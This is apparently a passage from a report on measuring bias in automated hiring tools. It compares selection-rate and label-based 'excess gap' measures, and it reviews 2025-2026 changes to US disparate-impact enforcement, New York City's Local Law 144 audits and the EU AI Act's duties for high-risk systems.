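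The Guidelines also have a section on fairness, which is much closer to the method. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) version, a test may be unfair if one group typically scores lower on it and the difference does not appear in a measure of job performance. An employer whose test has an adverse impact should generally investigate this where technically feasible. Because the investigation compares scores with performance, an evaluator could use Cohen's d before applying any decision rule.

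Ratings of video interviews would not be enough for this investigation, because they don't measure job performance. Even supervisors' ratings need checking, since the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical standards for validity studies* (2000) require employers to examine performance measures for bias, especially when the measures differ between groups. A gap in the labels is therefore a reason to examine them more closely before using them as a defence.

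The excess gap could also help at the third step. In the companion interview study, a model that used only words predicted the raters' scores almost as well as one that also used voice and video. Its average adverse impact ratio was higher, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A rejected applicant could offer such a model as the less harmful alternative.

### Federal policy since April 2025

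In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The EEOC then gave its staff until 30 September 2025 to close most pending investigations based only on disparate impact. It planned to send complainants letters permitting them to sue privately, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*.

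On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. It argued that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability will make decisions based on race. Its main example was New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department discarded promotion exam results because White firefighters had done better.

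The Office would keep disparate impact only to detect likely intentional discrimination. It would presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related, and an employer would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. It also rejected the Guidelines' validation rules as too burdensome, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that relates test scores to job performance.

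Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She writes that the legal question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She warns that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. An intent-based test fits such cases poorly, since an employer can buy a harmful model without intending or noticing the harm.

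The excess gap partly addresses the Office's worry about quotas. An employer who aims for equal selection rates has a reason to adjust results by group, but one who aims for an excess gap of zero doesn't have to offset differences in job performance. The comparison would also fit the Office's demand that plaintiffs prove causation. If good labels produce a small gap and the software produces a large one, differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain the large gap. If both gaps are equally large, the employer will argue that it did not create the disparity. However, under such a lenient standard for job-relatedness, few employers would need to collect the labels, and applicants rarely have access to them.

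The opinion does not change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private claims and state-law claims remain available, and the courts can disagree with the Office.

The Guidelines have lost much of their official support. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, removed references to them from its regulations, citing the June opinion. The change took effect on 31 July 2026 and has limited practical consequences for private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

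The EEOC plans to go further and rescind its interpretive rules in the Guidelines. National Law Review reports that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that the change would not bind other agencies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

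At the end of 2026, the four-fifths rule was still formally in effect for private employers, but the EEOC no longer pursued cases based only on unequal effects. Employers still had to keep the records needed to calculate selection rates. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that the government renewed this requirement in June, until 2029. No federal rule requires employers to record the decisions they would have made based on the true labels.

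### New York City and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion. Under rules the city began enforcing in July 2023, the auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each rate by the highest. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not require a comparison with the true labels. Such a comparison could help an employer explain a low ratio or help an applicant question a high one.

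For tools that produce scores, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median. This can make a disparity look smaller than it will be in practice. In the earlier example of two groups whose labels differ by a Cohen's d of 0.3, selecting the top 10% gave a ratio of 0.59. Selecting everyone above the median would include 56% of one group and 44% of the other, a ratio of 0.79.

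The European Union's AI Act classes some software as high-risk, including software for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The Act gives separate duties to the providers who develop these systems and the deployers who use them, much like the division that Scantamburlo and colleagues propose. Providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system.

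The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness measure or a permitted gap. A provider could usefully compare predictions with labels to test whether a model adds to a disparity, but finding no excess gap would not fulfil the duty to examine the data. That duty covers the labels too, so the provider would have to investigate the gap in decisions based on the labels instead of taking it as the baseline.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Whether they already bind a provider depends on the outcome of that proposal.
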